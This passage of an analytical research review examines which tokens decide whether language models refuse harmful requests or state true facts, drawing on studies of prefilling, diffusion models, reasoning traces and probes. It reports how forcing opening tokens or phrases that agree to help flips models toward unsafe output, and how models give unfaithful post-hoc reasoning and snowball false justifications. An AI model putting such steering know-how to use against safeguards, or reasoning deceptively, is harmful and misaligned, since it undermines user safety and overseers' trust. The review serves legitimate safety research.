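Shen and colleagues read the gap as a sign that models know when they should refuse. They then trained the models to prefer their own low-entropy responses, without safety labels. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 99.1% of jailbreak prompts after this training, up from 84.3%, while rewarding high entropy lowered the figure to 72.1%. But refusals are formulaic, and any text that a model has been trained on hundreds of times will have low entropy, so the training may simply have rewarded the formula. With longer training,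 the models did begin to refuse some harmless questions.

### What the first token settles

A token can appear in every refusal without determining whether the model refuses. "I" also begins many helpful answers. With its first token fixed as "I", Llama-2-7B-Chat answered a question about how to wrap a present neatly with "I'm glad you asked!" and gave instructions. Replacing "I" doesn't necessarily prevent a refusal either, since a refusal can just as well start with "As an AI" or "Sorry".

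Gu and colleagues ran a test that comes close to measuring how much the first token affects refusal. For 50 prompts designed to get past refusals, they set the first token of the response. In one version, they drew it at random from the first tokens of the model's own refusals, so it was "I" about seven times in eight and otherwise "As" or "It". In the other, it was always the neutral "Hi". The table shows the share of responses that contained none of the refusal phrases on a list.

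| First token | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 88% | 18% |
| "Hi" | 46% | 18% |
| Drawn from the model's own refusals | 6% | 0% |

The choice between "Hi" and a typical refusal token made a difference of 40 percentage points in Vicuna and 18 in Llama. Counting phrases is a crude way to detect harm, but GPT-4's ratings of the same responses, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5, also fell in Vicuna, from 3.46 with "Hi" to 1.34 with a refusal token. Gu and colleagues conclude that the refusal tokens activate a safety mechanism learned in training. The simpler explanation that these words usually lead into a refusal after a suspicious request fits the result equally well.

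The first token had little effect on harmless requests in most of the models. On 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, drawing the first token from the model's own refusals raised the refusal rate by one or two percentage points in three of the four models. In Gemma-2-9B, where that token was always "I", the rate rose from 12.0% to 20.8%.

The next few tokens constrain the response much more than the first. On 800 ordinary instructions, GPT-4's quality ratings for Llama-2-7B-Chat fell by about 1.5% with one fixed token, 11% with two and 24% with four. After "I", the model can still help or refuse, but "I cannot" leaves little room for a helpful answer. A refusal is often decided at the second or third token, where the alternatives to "cannot" include "can" and "have", so testing only the first token would miss it.

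### When a response turns later

Lyu and colleagues found that safety-trained models can be turned toward harmful content long after they have begun a sound refusal. They attribute this to the same consistency that keeps a refusal going. The model tends to continue whatever the latest text has started, including harmful text that appears in the middle of a refusal.

The result shows that a good opening does not guarantee a good ending, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Lyu and colleagues counted a continuation as harmful if its next 50 tokens contained none of a list of stock refusal phrases, so harmless text without those phrases would count too. Training a model to recover from a bad opening gave it much less protection further into the response, which is stronger evidence that the later positions are a separate problem.

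Separating shift from stake clarifies this objection. Later in a refusal, the stake can be high because some possible next tokens would lead to harmful text. But the loss is normally close to zero because the model gives those tokens almost no probability. An intervention that made them slightly more likely throughout a long refusal could still do damage, because the small losses would add up.

A refusal can also open like compliance. One response that Gu and colleagues print begins with an offer to help, then declines the harmful request in the next sentence. Any measure based only on the first few words would record it as compliance.

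Under ordinary sampling and mild interventions, the first few tokens of a refusal are probably still the most important, because that is where the model either refuses or starts to answer. After a sentence or two of refusal, it rarely reaches another point where it could do either, unless something forces it to. Interventions that ban or force tokens can create such a point anywhere in the response.

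### First in the text or first decided

In all the models discussed so far, the first token in the text is also the first one the model generates. That token might be influential because responses are expected to state their position at the start, or because every token generated later has to fit with it.

Diffusion language models make it possible to separate the two. They start with a response that is all blanks. At each step the model predicts a token for every position, fills in some of the blanks and leaves the rest for later, so it can choose a word in the middle of the response before it chooses the first one. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied refusals in two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, in *Beyond Token Positions*.

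Without intervention, both models refuse much as other models do. On one benchmark, 97.4% of LLaDA's safe responses followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." The models most often predicted the words "sorry" and "can't" within the first 8% of steps and the first 8% of positions, so the start of the text is usually still generated early.

To separate them, Wang and colleagues put the sentence "I'm sorry, I can't help you." at different points in a 128-token response. They always fixed it before the first step, so only its position varied. The table shows the share of unsafe responses from the base versions, which have no safety training.

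| Where the refusal sentence begins | LLaDA-8B base | Dream-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| No sentence | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| Token 1 | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| Token 16 | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| Token 32 | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| Token 64 | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| Token 96 | 41.9% | 60.4% |

In LLaDA, a refusal sentence halfway through the response still cut unsafe responses by more than half, so being decided first has an effect apart from position. Position also matters, and much more in Dream, where a refusal sentence at token 96 made little difference. A phrase that agrees to help had the opposite effect on the safety-trained versions. In LLaDA, it raised unsafe responses from 1.3% to 93.9% at the start of the response and to 29.7% at token 96. In Dream, the rate with the phrase at token 96 was only 5.1%. Wang and colleagues write that early decisions affect safety regardless of position, which is too strong for Dream.

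Part of the effect of position may be mechanical. A refusal that starts at token 96 follows 95 other tokens, and any harmful content in them makes the whole response unsafe. A phrase agreeing to help that starts at token 96 leaves few tokens for the help itself.

Wang and colleagues also varied the timing. On 100 prompts, they waited until a chosen step and then fixed the word "sorry" or "can't" wherever the model currently ranked it first. In the base models, this reduced unsafe responses when done in the earliest steps and had almost no effect after step 8. However, if the model no longer ranked either word first at the chosen step, nothing was fixed and the response stayed the same. The effect may therefore have faded because there were fewer places to fix either word, not because fixing them had stopped working.

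In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses and 96% of Dream's, a refusal word was at some step the top prediction for one of the first 16 positions. The models settled on a refusal word in only 4% and 2% of these cases, respectively, compared with 98% and 100% of the safe responses. In LLaDA, the refusal signal lasted an average of 21 steps before a safe response and 7 before an unsafe one.

The 96% and 98% probably overstate how often the models came close to refusing. The list of refusal words for Dream includes "information", "important" and "really", which can easily appear in a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues removed words that were also common in harmless responses, but the harmless responses they used came from programming tasks, where such words are rare. The word list is less likely to explain the difference in how long the signals lasted, since the same list applied to both groups.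 That difference suggests that a refusal in these models depends on whether the refusal words stay ahead long enough for the model to settle on them. In a model that writes from left to right, the corresponding moment lasts a single token.

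## When reasoning models settle on a refusal

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes for thousands of tokens, so a refusal begins near the end of the output. The outcome may be fixed long before that, and the decisive position could be anywhere from the first word of the reasoning to the first word of the answer. The prompt alone may also fix the outcome, in which case no position in the response is decisive.

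### Reading the outcome in advance

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested how early it becomes predictable whether a model will refuse, using four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. The models received 2,500 harmful requests written to get past refusals and 6,750 harmless ones that tend to trigger refusals. A final answer counted as a refusal if at least three of four safety classifiers judged it to be one.

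A linear probe was fitted to predict refusal from the hidden state of each response's first reasoning token, meaning the last layer's activations at that position. The probe computes a weighted sum of those activations and turns it into a probability of refusal. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random refusal above a random compliant answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On responses held out from the fitting, AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95. Balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on refusals and its accuracy on compliant answers, was 76% to 88%. AUROC was 0.90 to 0.97 when harmful and harmless requests were pooled, but a probe can do well on a mixture just by detecting which requests are harmful.

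A second probe, given only the text of the first token, scored between 0.50 and 0.60. For Olmo it scored exactly 0.500 with no spread, as it would if the first word were always the same. The information is therefore in the activations, and someone reading the text cannot see it.

Ri and colleagues also fitted probes at 20 positions in the prompt. The probes predicted poorly over most of the user's request but much better near its end, before the model had written anything. Some of that improvement is inevitable, since a request may not make full sense until its last words.

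To follow the signal through the reasoning, they measured how far apart the eventual refusals and compliant answers were:

J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / tr Σ_W(t)

Here μ_R and μ_C are the average hidden states of the two groups at relative position t, and tr Σ_W is the spread within the groups. J was high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the end. Halfway through, different responses are in the middle of different sentences, which increases the spread within each group and could lower J even if the hidden states still encode the decision.

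### What the rest of the reasoning adds

An outcome can be predictable at the start and still depend on the reasoning. Ri and colleagues sampled eight reasoning traces per prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length. They then sampled eight final answers from each cut. If q_m is the share of refusals among the answers from trace m, then

Continuation variance = E_m[4 q_m (1 − q_m)]

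where E_m is the average over traces. The value is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if they split evenly. For fair coin flips, its expected value is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, because eight flips often split unevenly by chance.

In all four models, continuation variance was already below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning, and it kept falling. A value of 0.2 could mean that every trace leads to the same outcome in about 94% of its continuations. It could also mean that 77% of traces are settled and the other 23% are equally likely to end either way, in which case a late intervention could still do a lot of damage to that minority.

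Low variance at a cut also doesn't mean that the answer will stay the same as reasoning continues. A trace that gives eight refusals at the first cut and eight compliant answers at the last has zero variance at both. As Ri and colleagues describe the procedure, the model gives its final answers right after the cut, so variance measures how consistently it would answer if it stopped reasoning there. Some answers do change later, since longer reasoning raised compliance in most of the models.

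Cutting reasoning short may have effects of its own. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies how models decide whether to intervene, found that truncating the reasoning changed many decisions, and that replacing the removed part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more of them.

Ri and colleagues also tested whether apparent changes of mind in the reasoning affect the final answer. Three language models labeled each sentence as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once. The researchers sampled 100 final answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect, and about three quarters came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. Samples of this size would usually miss a 10-point shift from an even split. Of the switches with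 a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so the reasoning does sometimes change the outcome.

Finally, Ri and colleagues compared 32 answers per prompt with reasoning turned on and 32 with it off. The majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the set of requests. No model improved on both sets. With reasoning on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply with more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones, while GPT-OSS did the opposite. Reasoning therefore mostly changed how ready the models were to refuse, much as system prompts did in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study. Ri and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is largely after-the-fact rationalization. That conclusion is too strong if turning reasoning on can change the majority outcome for as many as 30% of prompts.

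### Replacing the first reasoning token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied distilled models, which are small models trained on reasoning written by a larger one, in this case DeepSeek-R1. They compared three of these with ordinary chat models from the same families. To find a refusal direction for each layer, they switched off parts of the chat model that contribute to refusals and recorded how its activations changed. They then measured the refusal signal at each token t:

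S_t = (1/L) Σ_l h_{l,t} · v_l

where L is the number of layers, h_{l,t} is the activation in layer l, and v_l is that layer's refusal direction.

While the models read a harmful prompt, the signal was broadly similar in the chat and distilled models. At the first generated token, it stayed high in the chat models and dropped sharply in the distilled ones. The gap widened by 189% of the signal's average size in the distilled Llama-8B, by 100% in Qwen-14B and by only 20% in Qwen-7B. Part of this difference may come from the first word itself, since the chat models often begin a refusal with "I'm sorry", while the distilled models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse. The signal also dropped in the distilled Llama on harmless requests.

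A more direct test was to write the first tokens of the model's reasoning for it. The table shows the share of harmful responses on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of 313 harmful requests.

| Supplied opening | Distilled Qwen-7B | Distilled Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 37.4% |
| "Safety" | 20.1% | 4.5% |
| "Safety first" | 22.7% | 3.8% |
| "Safety first." | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| "Think safety first." | 27.8% | 8.3% |
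| "Please think safety first." | 15.7% | 7.3% |
| "Let's think safety first." | 25.9% | 9.9% |
| "Let's think about safety." | 19.8% | 7.7% |
| "Let's think about safety first." | 24.6% | 10.5% |

A one-token opening cut harmful responses by more than half in Qwen and by nearly nine tenths in Llama. Longer openings were not reliably better. Many of the differences between openings are within sampling error, and each length was tested with only one wording, so the effect of length can't be separated from the effect of the words. Adding the refusal direction to the activations at the first token, without supplying any text, had a similar effect, reducing harmful responses to 15.0% in Qwen and 7.3% in Llama.

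The test didn't include a neutral opening, so some of the benefit may come from not starting with "Okay". In Gu and colleagues' similar test, even the neutral "Hi" sharply reduced apparent compliance in Vicuna. The wording probably matters too. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) inserted short phrases into the reasoning of models that handle images and text in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*. "Wait, think safely" brought the next steps above a safety threshold, but "Wait, think again" did not.

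The eight-token opening made responses safer but also raised over-refusal, from 13.2% to 38.0% in the distilled Qwen and from 5.2% to 22.4% in Llama. If every response that wasn't harmful counts as a refusal, d′ went from 1.14 to 0.99 in Qwen and from 1.95 to 2.01 in Llama. The opening therefore made both models more likely to refuse but hardly changed how well they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. In Qwen3-8B, d′ rose from 3.7 to 4.3, though its harmful-response rate with the opening, 0.3%, amounts to a single response. Yang and colleagues give no over-refusal figures for "Safety" alone, but they use the result to motivate SafeToken, a learned token placed at the same position.

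### Predicting an outcome and causing it

These results can both be true because the probe predicts what happens when the model picks its own tokens, while the test with supplied openings measures what happens when someone else picks the first one. A different first token can therefore matter a lot even if the model had settled on its answer before writing anything.

Let V(s) here be the chance of a refusal from prefix s. In the last layer of the distilled Llama, "Okay" had a probability of 55% and "Alright" 45%, so by the averaging rule

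V(s₀) ≈ 0.55 · V(s₀ + "Okay") + 0.45 · V(s₀ + "Alright")

"Safety" has almost no weight in this average. Even a probe that estimated V(s₀) perfectly would not reveal what happens after "Safety".

Suppose two kinds of harmful request are equally common. After "Okay", the model refuses the first kind 90% of the time and the second kind 10% of the time. A probe that can tell the two kinds apart predicts refusal with an AUROC of 0.90, which is within the range that Ri and colleagues found. Now suppose that after "Safety" the model refuses 98% of the first kind and 80% of the second. Forcing that token cuts compliance from 50% to 11%, even though the probe predicted refusals well in ordinary responses. The first token has a high stake for the second kind of request, but this hardly ever shows up in ordinary sampling.

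A probe can also work well even when the refusal signal drops sharply. If S averages 5 for eventual refusals and 3 for compliant answers, and both averages fall by 4, the gap between them is still 2. Ri and colleagues found the two outcomes well separated at the first token in the distilled Llama, the model with the largest drop.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave five small chat models questions with two possible answers and fitted probes to the activations just before the reasoning began. On a task about spotting anachronisms, the probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. To test whether the reasoning still affected the answer, the researchers supplied reasoning that contained a mistake, and every model reversed more than half of its correct answers on that task.

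They also steered the models along the probe's direction, which flipped answers more often than steering in random directions of the same size, so the direction also had some causal influence. In a reasoning model, however, neither kind of steering flipped many answers, so how well a direction predicts an outcome is a poor guide to how much steering along it will change that outcome.

### Forks within the reasoning

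The evidence that models don't settle on a refusal early comes from varying the reasoning while keeping the prompt fixed. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) sampled five reasoning traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, and five answers from each trace. It scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the prompt alone determined whether the model refused, fixing the reasoning as well would barely change how much the scores varied. The table shows the average standard deviation of the scores.

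| Model | Prompt fixed | Prompt and reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of the fall in standard deviation comes from using smaller groups. If one answer in 25 complies purely by chance, the standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 answers but averages 0.08 over five groups of five. This 59% fall occurs without any influence from the reasoning, and it is larger than the fall in any model except GPT-OSS, which had a 93% fall.

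Individual prompts give better evidence. For one request about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled ten new answers from each of the distilled Llama's five traces. Two traces led to full compliance every time and three to refusal every time, a split that chance can't plausibly explain. The researchers selected such prompts on purpose, so the results don't show how common these forks are.

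In the distilled Llama, many of these forks came in the first sentence. One prompt asked for insulting comments about a classmate. When the first sentence of the reasoning included "the user is asking for help", the average score over 15 continuations was 0.00. When it began "Okay, so I need to come up with some comments", the score was 0.99. Because both sentences begin with "Okay, so", the two paths diverge a few tokens into the reasoning. The same sentences had nearly the same effect in the distilled Qwen.

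This fits the low continuation variance, because Ri and colleagues made their earliest cut at 20% of the reasoning, which is usually after the first sentence. Their measure therefore cannot show whether the prompt or the opening sentence fixed the outcome.

In GPT-OSS-20B, on prompts selected in the same way, the outcome instead became settled gradually over the reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distilled models may have learned the form of deliberation without its full function. But GPT-OSS is also larger and had explicit safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause of the difference. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) found that how well probes predicted an answer's safety depended on how much of the reasoning they had covered and how far ahead they had to predict.

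Changing the reasoning after its first token can also change the outcome. Ghosal and colleagues found that correcting only the first one to three steps was usually enough to make the whole response safe. Without the corrective phrase, even the safest of up to 20 candidate next steps left the reasoning below the safety threshold, so safe paths existed but the models almost never took them. The researchers didn't test corrections that began late, so it's unclear whether those would work too.

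Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, looked for natural turning points. Sentences questioning whether a request is harmful were common in safe responses and nearly absent from unsafe ones. Entropy averaged 1.30 just before these sentences and 1.47 before other kinds. Kim and colleagues interpret the lower figure as a sign that the model's decision is becoming fixed, but it may only mean that a stock phrase such as "Wait, let me think again" is easy to predict.

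Kim and colleagues' method inserts such questions where entropy drops. When Ri and colleagues tried it, harmful compliance fell and over-refusal rose in all four models. In Olmo, harmful compliance fell from 70.6% to 32.5% and over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 44.9%. Intervening in the middle of the reasoning can therefore have a large effect on refusals, even if the model's own reversals there seldom matter.

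### Where the reasoning ends

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found signs that the end of the reasoning is a second decisive point. They trained a probe to recognize refusals and applied it to every token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, including the distilled Llama-8B and Qwen-7B, the refusal score rose during the reasoning, leveled off and then fell abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety records, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no fall. Cutting the reasoning short made the fall smaller and refusals more frequent.

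The probe may partly detect harmful subject matter, because all the refusals in its training data came from harmful requests and all the other answers came from ordinary conversations. The high score before the fall may therefore not reflect an intention to refuse. Sensitivity to subject matter could also explain why the score stays high through the middle of the reasoning in the same distilled models where Yang and colleagues found the refusal signal dropping at the start.

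Yin and colleagues traced the fall to a small set of attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads brought harmful responses below 10%. These heads therefore affect refusals, but disabling a head changes its output at every position, so the result doesn't show that the damage happens at the last few tokens.

Those last tokens are a fixed marker that ends the reasoning, so the model's next real choice is the first word of the answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues' figures suggest that this choice still matters in the distilled models, where scores varied noticeably even when the reasoning was held constant. Some of that variation will reflect how detailed the compliant answers were. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, likewise found that refusal in the distilled Llama depends on the model's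 activations as well as the reasoning text.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the answer almost always followed from the reasoning, but only when the model chose the first words of its answer itself. Banning or forcing a token at the start of the answer could still flip the outcome, just as "Safety" did at the start of the reasoning in the distilled models.

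## The tokens that carry a factual answer

Refusals are easy to recognize by their wording, but a false answer can read exactly like a true one. To find what decides whether an answer is true, an obvious place to look is where the response states the fact. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Connecticut and the model replies:

The capital of Connecticut is **Hartford**, an iconic city.

The words in ordinary type could change without making the answer false. "That would be" could replace the opening, and the description at the end could be cut. But replacing "Hartford" with "New Haven" makes the answer false. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) call tokens like "Hartford" exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that, if modified, change whether the answer is correct, whatever comes later in the response.

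Taken literally, the definition covers more than the name, since changing "is" to "isn't" would also make the answer false. In practice, the researchers searched the response for the known answer or had a language model extract the short answer from it. The definition also excludes later text, whereas the stake includes everything the model would go on to write, including a correction. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models can retract their wrong answers but seldom do, so the definition and the stake should usually agree.

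### Where activations reveal an error

Orgad and colleagues took two models, each in a base and a chat version, and had them give free-form answers, using greedy decoding, to questions from ten datasets, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict from the activations at a single token whether the answer was right, and compared the results across tokens and layers. The table shows the probes' AUROC for the chat versions on three datasets. In the pronoun questions, the model has to say which of two people a "he" or "she" refers to.

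| Model and questions | End of the question | End of the response | Last exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, trivia | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, pronouns | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, trivia | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, pronouns | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Probes at the exact answer usually beat probes at the end of the response by 2 to 18 points. In the base version of Mistral, however, they did one point better on trivia and one point worse on questions about film roles.

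The signal was also strong immediately after the prompt. It weakened as the response went on, then rose again at the exact answer. Orgad and colleagues suggest that the early signal reflects the model's general ability to answer the question. *DRIFT* (2026) also found evidence of an early signal. Its detector for Qwen2.5-7B lost only 4.9 points of AUROC when given the question and the first 5% of the answer instead of the whole answer.

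The early signal can't distinguish between possible answers to the same question, because activations at the end of the question are identical whichever answer follows. When Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses per question, the model answered some questions correctly about as often as incorrectly. The prompt did not determine the outcome in those cases, so V must have moved toward 0 or 1 somewhere in the response. The probe could often tell the right answers from the wrong ones, and using it to choose one of the 30 responses raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points for some types of question on which the model showed no preference for the right answer.

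The peak in the signal doesn't show where the model chooses its answer. The activations at a token are computed with that token as input, so a probe on the last token of an answer reads activations that already reflect the answer. The choice of a name depends on the activations just before it, where probes did worse. The signal also may not track truth in general. A probe trained on one dataset rarely beat a simple logit-based measure on another, unless the two datasets required similar skills.

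### Signals from the question and from the answer

A probe could classify an answer as true or false by comparing it with the question or by detecting signs of error in the answer alone. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, tried to separate these possibilities. In their example, a model asked about the capital of South Carolina answers "Columbia" and describes the city. The exact question tokens are "capital" and "South Carolina", and the exact answer token is "Columbia".

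The study covered 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions. Luo and colleagues estimated how much each of the probe's predictions depended on attention to the exact question tokens. The estimates formed two clusters, one near zero and one much higher. They then blocked all later tokens from attending to the exact question tokens and ran the probe again. They classed a case as question-anchored if the prediction changed and as answer-anchored if it did not.

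The researchers had used this same blocking to define the two groups, so the large difference between the groups under blocking was guaranteed. Two other tests provide stronger evidence. In one, the researchers took correct answers and replaced the subject of the question with a subject from another question. In the other, they removed the question and gave the model only its own answer. In both tests, the probe's output changed much more for question-anchored cases. Blocking randomly chosen question tokens had little effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the results.

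The distinction also has some practical use. In three of the models, a further probe could distinguish the two groups using unaltered activations, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93. Luo and colleagues used this probe to combine two specialized truthfulness probes, which raised the AUROC for Llama-3-8B from 0.78 to 0.81 on trivia and from 0.70 to 0.75 on real search queries. Combining the same two probes at random lowered the AUROC to 0.69 and 0.67. A second method, which adjusts attention between answer and question, reached 0.83 and 0.79 but had more parameters to train.

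Question-anchored answers were more often correct and more often about well-known subjects. Luo and colleagues conclude that models rely on the question when they know the fact and on patterns in their own answer when they don't. The way answers were sorted into the two groups could explain part of this difference. Hiding the question probably makes any answer look less well supported, so a verdict of "false" would tend to stay the same, and the answer would be classed as answer-anchored. That group would then contain more wrong answers regardless of what the model relied on.

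All these tests changed the probe's output for an answer the model had already written, but none changed the answer. They therefore help explain how a detector works but don't show which tokens an intervention should avoid.

### The first token of a false name

Many exact answers are several tokens long, and the tokens differ. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) tested how well simple measures such as entropy separate false tokens from the rest. Snel and Oh used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which annotators marked the false or unsupported stretches. They recomputed the logits for four models, each with about 1,400 to 1,950 marked stretches.

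The AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token of a false stretch but only slightly above 0.5, little better than guessing, for later tokens in the same stretch. The pattern held in all four models, though the first token was much easier to detect in some responses than in others.

Some of that 0.8 may come from where false stretches start rather than from their falsehood. They often start at the beginning of a phrase, where the next word is harder to predict than in the middle. Snel and Oh compared the first false tokens with true tokens in general. Comparing them with the first tokens of true names would have been a stricter test.

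A two-token surname shows why the later tokens are so hard to detect. Suppose a user asks who created the Moomins, the troll family in a series of Finnish children's books. The right answer is Jansson, but the model also gives some probability to Lindgren, who wrote the Pippi Longstocking books. Assume the model splits the names into "Jans" + "son" and "Lind" + "gren", has the probabilities shown in the table, and never corrects itself.

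| Position | Probabilities | Entropy | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | "Jans" 0.6, "Lind" 0.4 | 0.673 | 0.99 |
| Second token after "Jans" | "son" 0.99, "en" 0.01 | 0.056 | 1 |
| Second token after "Lind" | "gren" 0.99, "qvist" 0.01 | 0.056 | 0 |

The model's probability is spread across different names before it starts writing one, but once it has begun a name, the ending is almost certain. A detector applied to "gren" therefore measures high confidence within an ordinary surname. The choice of ending doesn't affect whether the answer is correct, because Lindgren and Lindqvist are equally wrong.

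The second token of the true name has the same entropy and the highest possible stake, since "Jansen" would be false. As at the two positions compared earlier, a small push toward the wrong token does most of its damage where the choice is close, which here is the first token, while banning the correct token can make the name wrong at either position.

*Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) perturbs activations just before the answer begins, on the grounds that later perturbations often change only the answer's wording. This makes sense for small perturbations, which would rarely turn "son" into "en".

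The token that decides whether an answer is correct can also be the second one. If a model is asked who wrote Pippi Longstocking and gives substantial probability to both "Lindgren" and "Lindqvist", the first token, "Lind", fits both names, and the next token determines whether the answer is correct. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports many such errors in short answers from nine chat models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, the model had given a probability of at least 20% to tokens that could begin the correct answer, and this share rose with model size. In about 80% of these cases, the model began with such a token but continued with a wrong answer, for example "Adam Lambert" instead of "Adam Smith".

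It is doubtful that the 80% are failures to commit to an answer the model had available, which is how Yeom and colleagues describe all these cases. A high probability for "Adam" may come entirely from Adam Lambert, and they acknowledge that their measure can't separate him from the correct answer. Some of the answers may also be correct but counted as errors because the list of accepted names omits them.

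The remaining 20% are better evidence. In these cases, the model gave the first token of the right answer a substantial probability but chose another token, such as the start of "Moscow" when the answer was Saint Petersburg. These cases made up 3% to 10% of all wrong answers. A small intervention could make many of these answers true, but it could also make an equally close right answer false.

A model can be extremely confident in a phrase once it has started it. In chat models with at least 70 billion parameters, Yeom and colleagues measured an entropy of only 0.05 to 0.10 at the second token in cases like "George Washington", where the model started the right name but continued to a different one, George Washington Carver.

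### When the answer begins with yes or no

In answers to yes-or-no questions, the exact answer is often the first word, and the rest of the response has to justify it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues studied this in GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which was then based on GPT-3.5. They wrote three sets of 500 questions: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 began its answer with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time.

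These questions take several steps to work out, but a model that starts with its answer has to reach it in one step. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of them correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%. Both figures overstate the models' weakness, because the right answer was "Yes" to every question about primes and "No" to every question about senators or flights. A model that habitually answered "No" about primes and "Yes" about senators and flights would get every question wrong.

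After giving a wrong verdict, the models justified it with claims they could often identify as false, apparently to stay consistent with the verdict. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677, which is prime, was not prime, and gave the factorization 13 × 745, which equals 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Overall, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications when they were presented in isolation, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

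They did not swap the first word and let the model continue, which would have measured that word's stake directly. For primes, though, part of the stake can be deduced. Every factorization of a prime into smaller numbers is false, so after "No" the model can't truthfully justify its answer with one, and V is zero unless the model retracts the answer.

Error rates were about as high at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 as under greedy decoding, which suggests that the models often gave the wrong verdict a much higher probability than the right one. Asking the models to think step by step eliminated the errors on senators and reduced them to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. The models then reasoned before giving a verdict, although errors in the early steps could still lead to more errors later.

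Many newer models reason before they answer by default, so the written "yes" or "no" now comes closer to the end, but the reasoning can still depend on the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested 15 frontier models on pairs of questions that differed only in the order of the two things compared, so answering "No" to both would be contradictory. The models often produced reasoning that supported a biased answer, and some switched arguments to answer "No" both times. In such cases, the answer may be what Cox and colleagues call pre-committed, or fixed before the reasoning begins. If so, the first written "yes" or "no" only states a decision the model has already made.

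Errors still snowball from one claim to the next in later models. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) checked the claims in long answers by Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely, with roughly half of claims unsupported after an unsupported one and about 29% after a supported one. Larger models made fewer errors to begin with, but their errors clustered more.

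Clustering alone doesn't prove that one error causes the next, since neighboring claims often concern the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti left out responses whose claims were all supported or all unsupported, which controls for the overall difficulty of the topic but not for difficult passages within a response. Another experiment altered token probabilities only between one false claim and the next, and prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. This is causal evidence that the words between the claims affect the second one. But the alteration relied on a stronger model's probabilities, so some of the benefit may come from knowledge that the smaller model lacked.

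### Where an error shows and where it starts

Probes and entropy can show that a false answer is recognizable at a certain token, but not that changing that token would have prevented it. Suppose the response about the Moomins had first called their creator "the Swedish author". "Lind" might then have had a probability of 95%. A detector would find the error at the surname, but the error began at "Swedish", and protecting the surname from interventions would only have preserved it.

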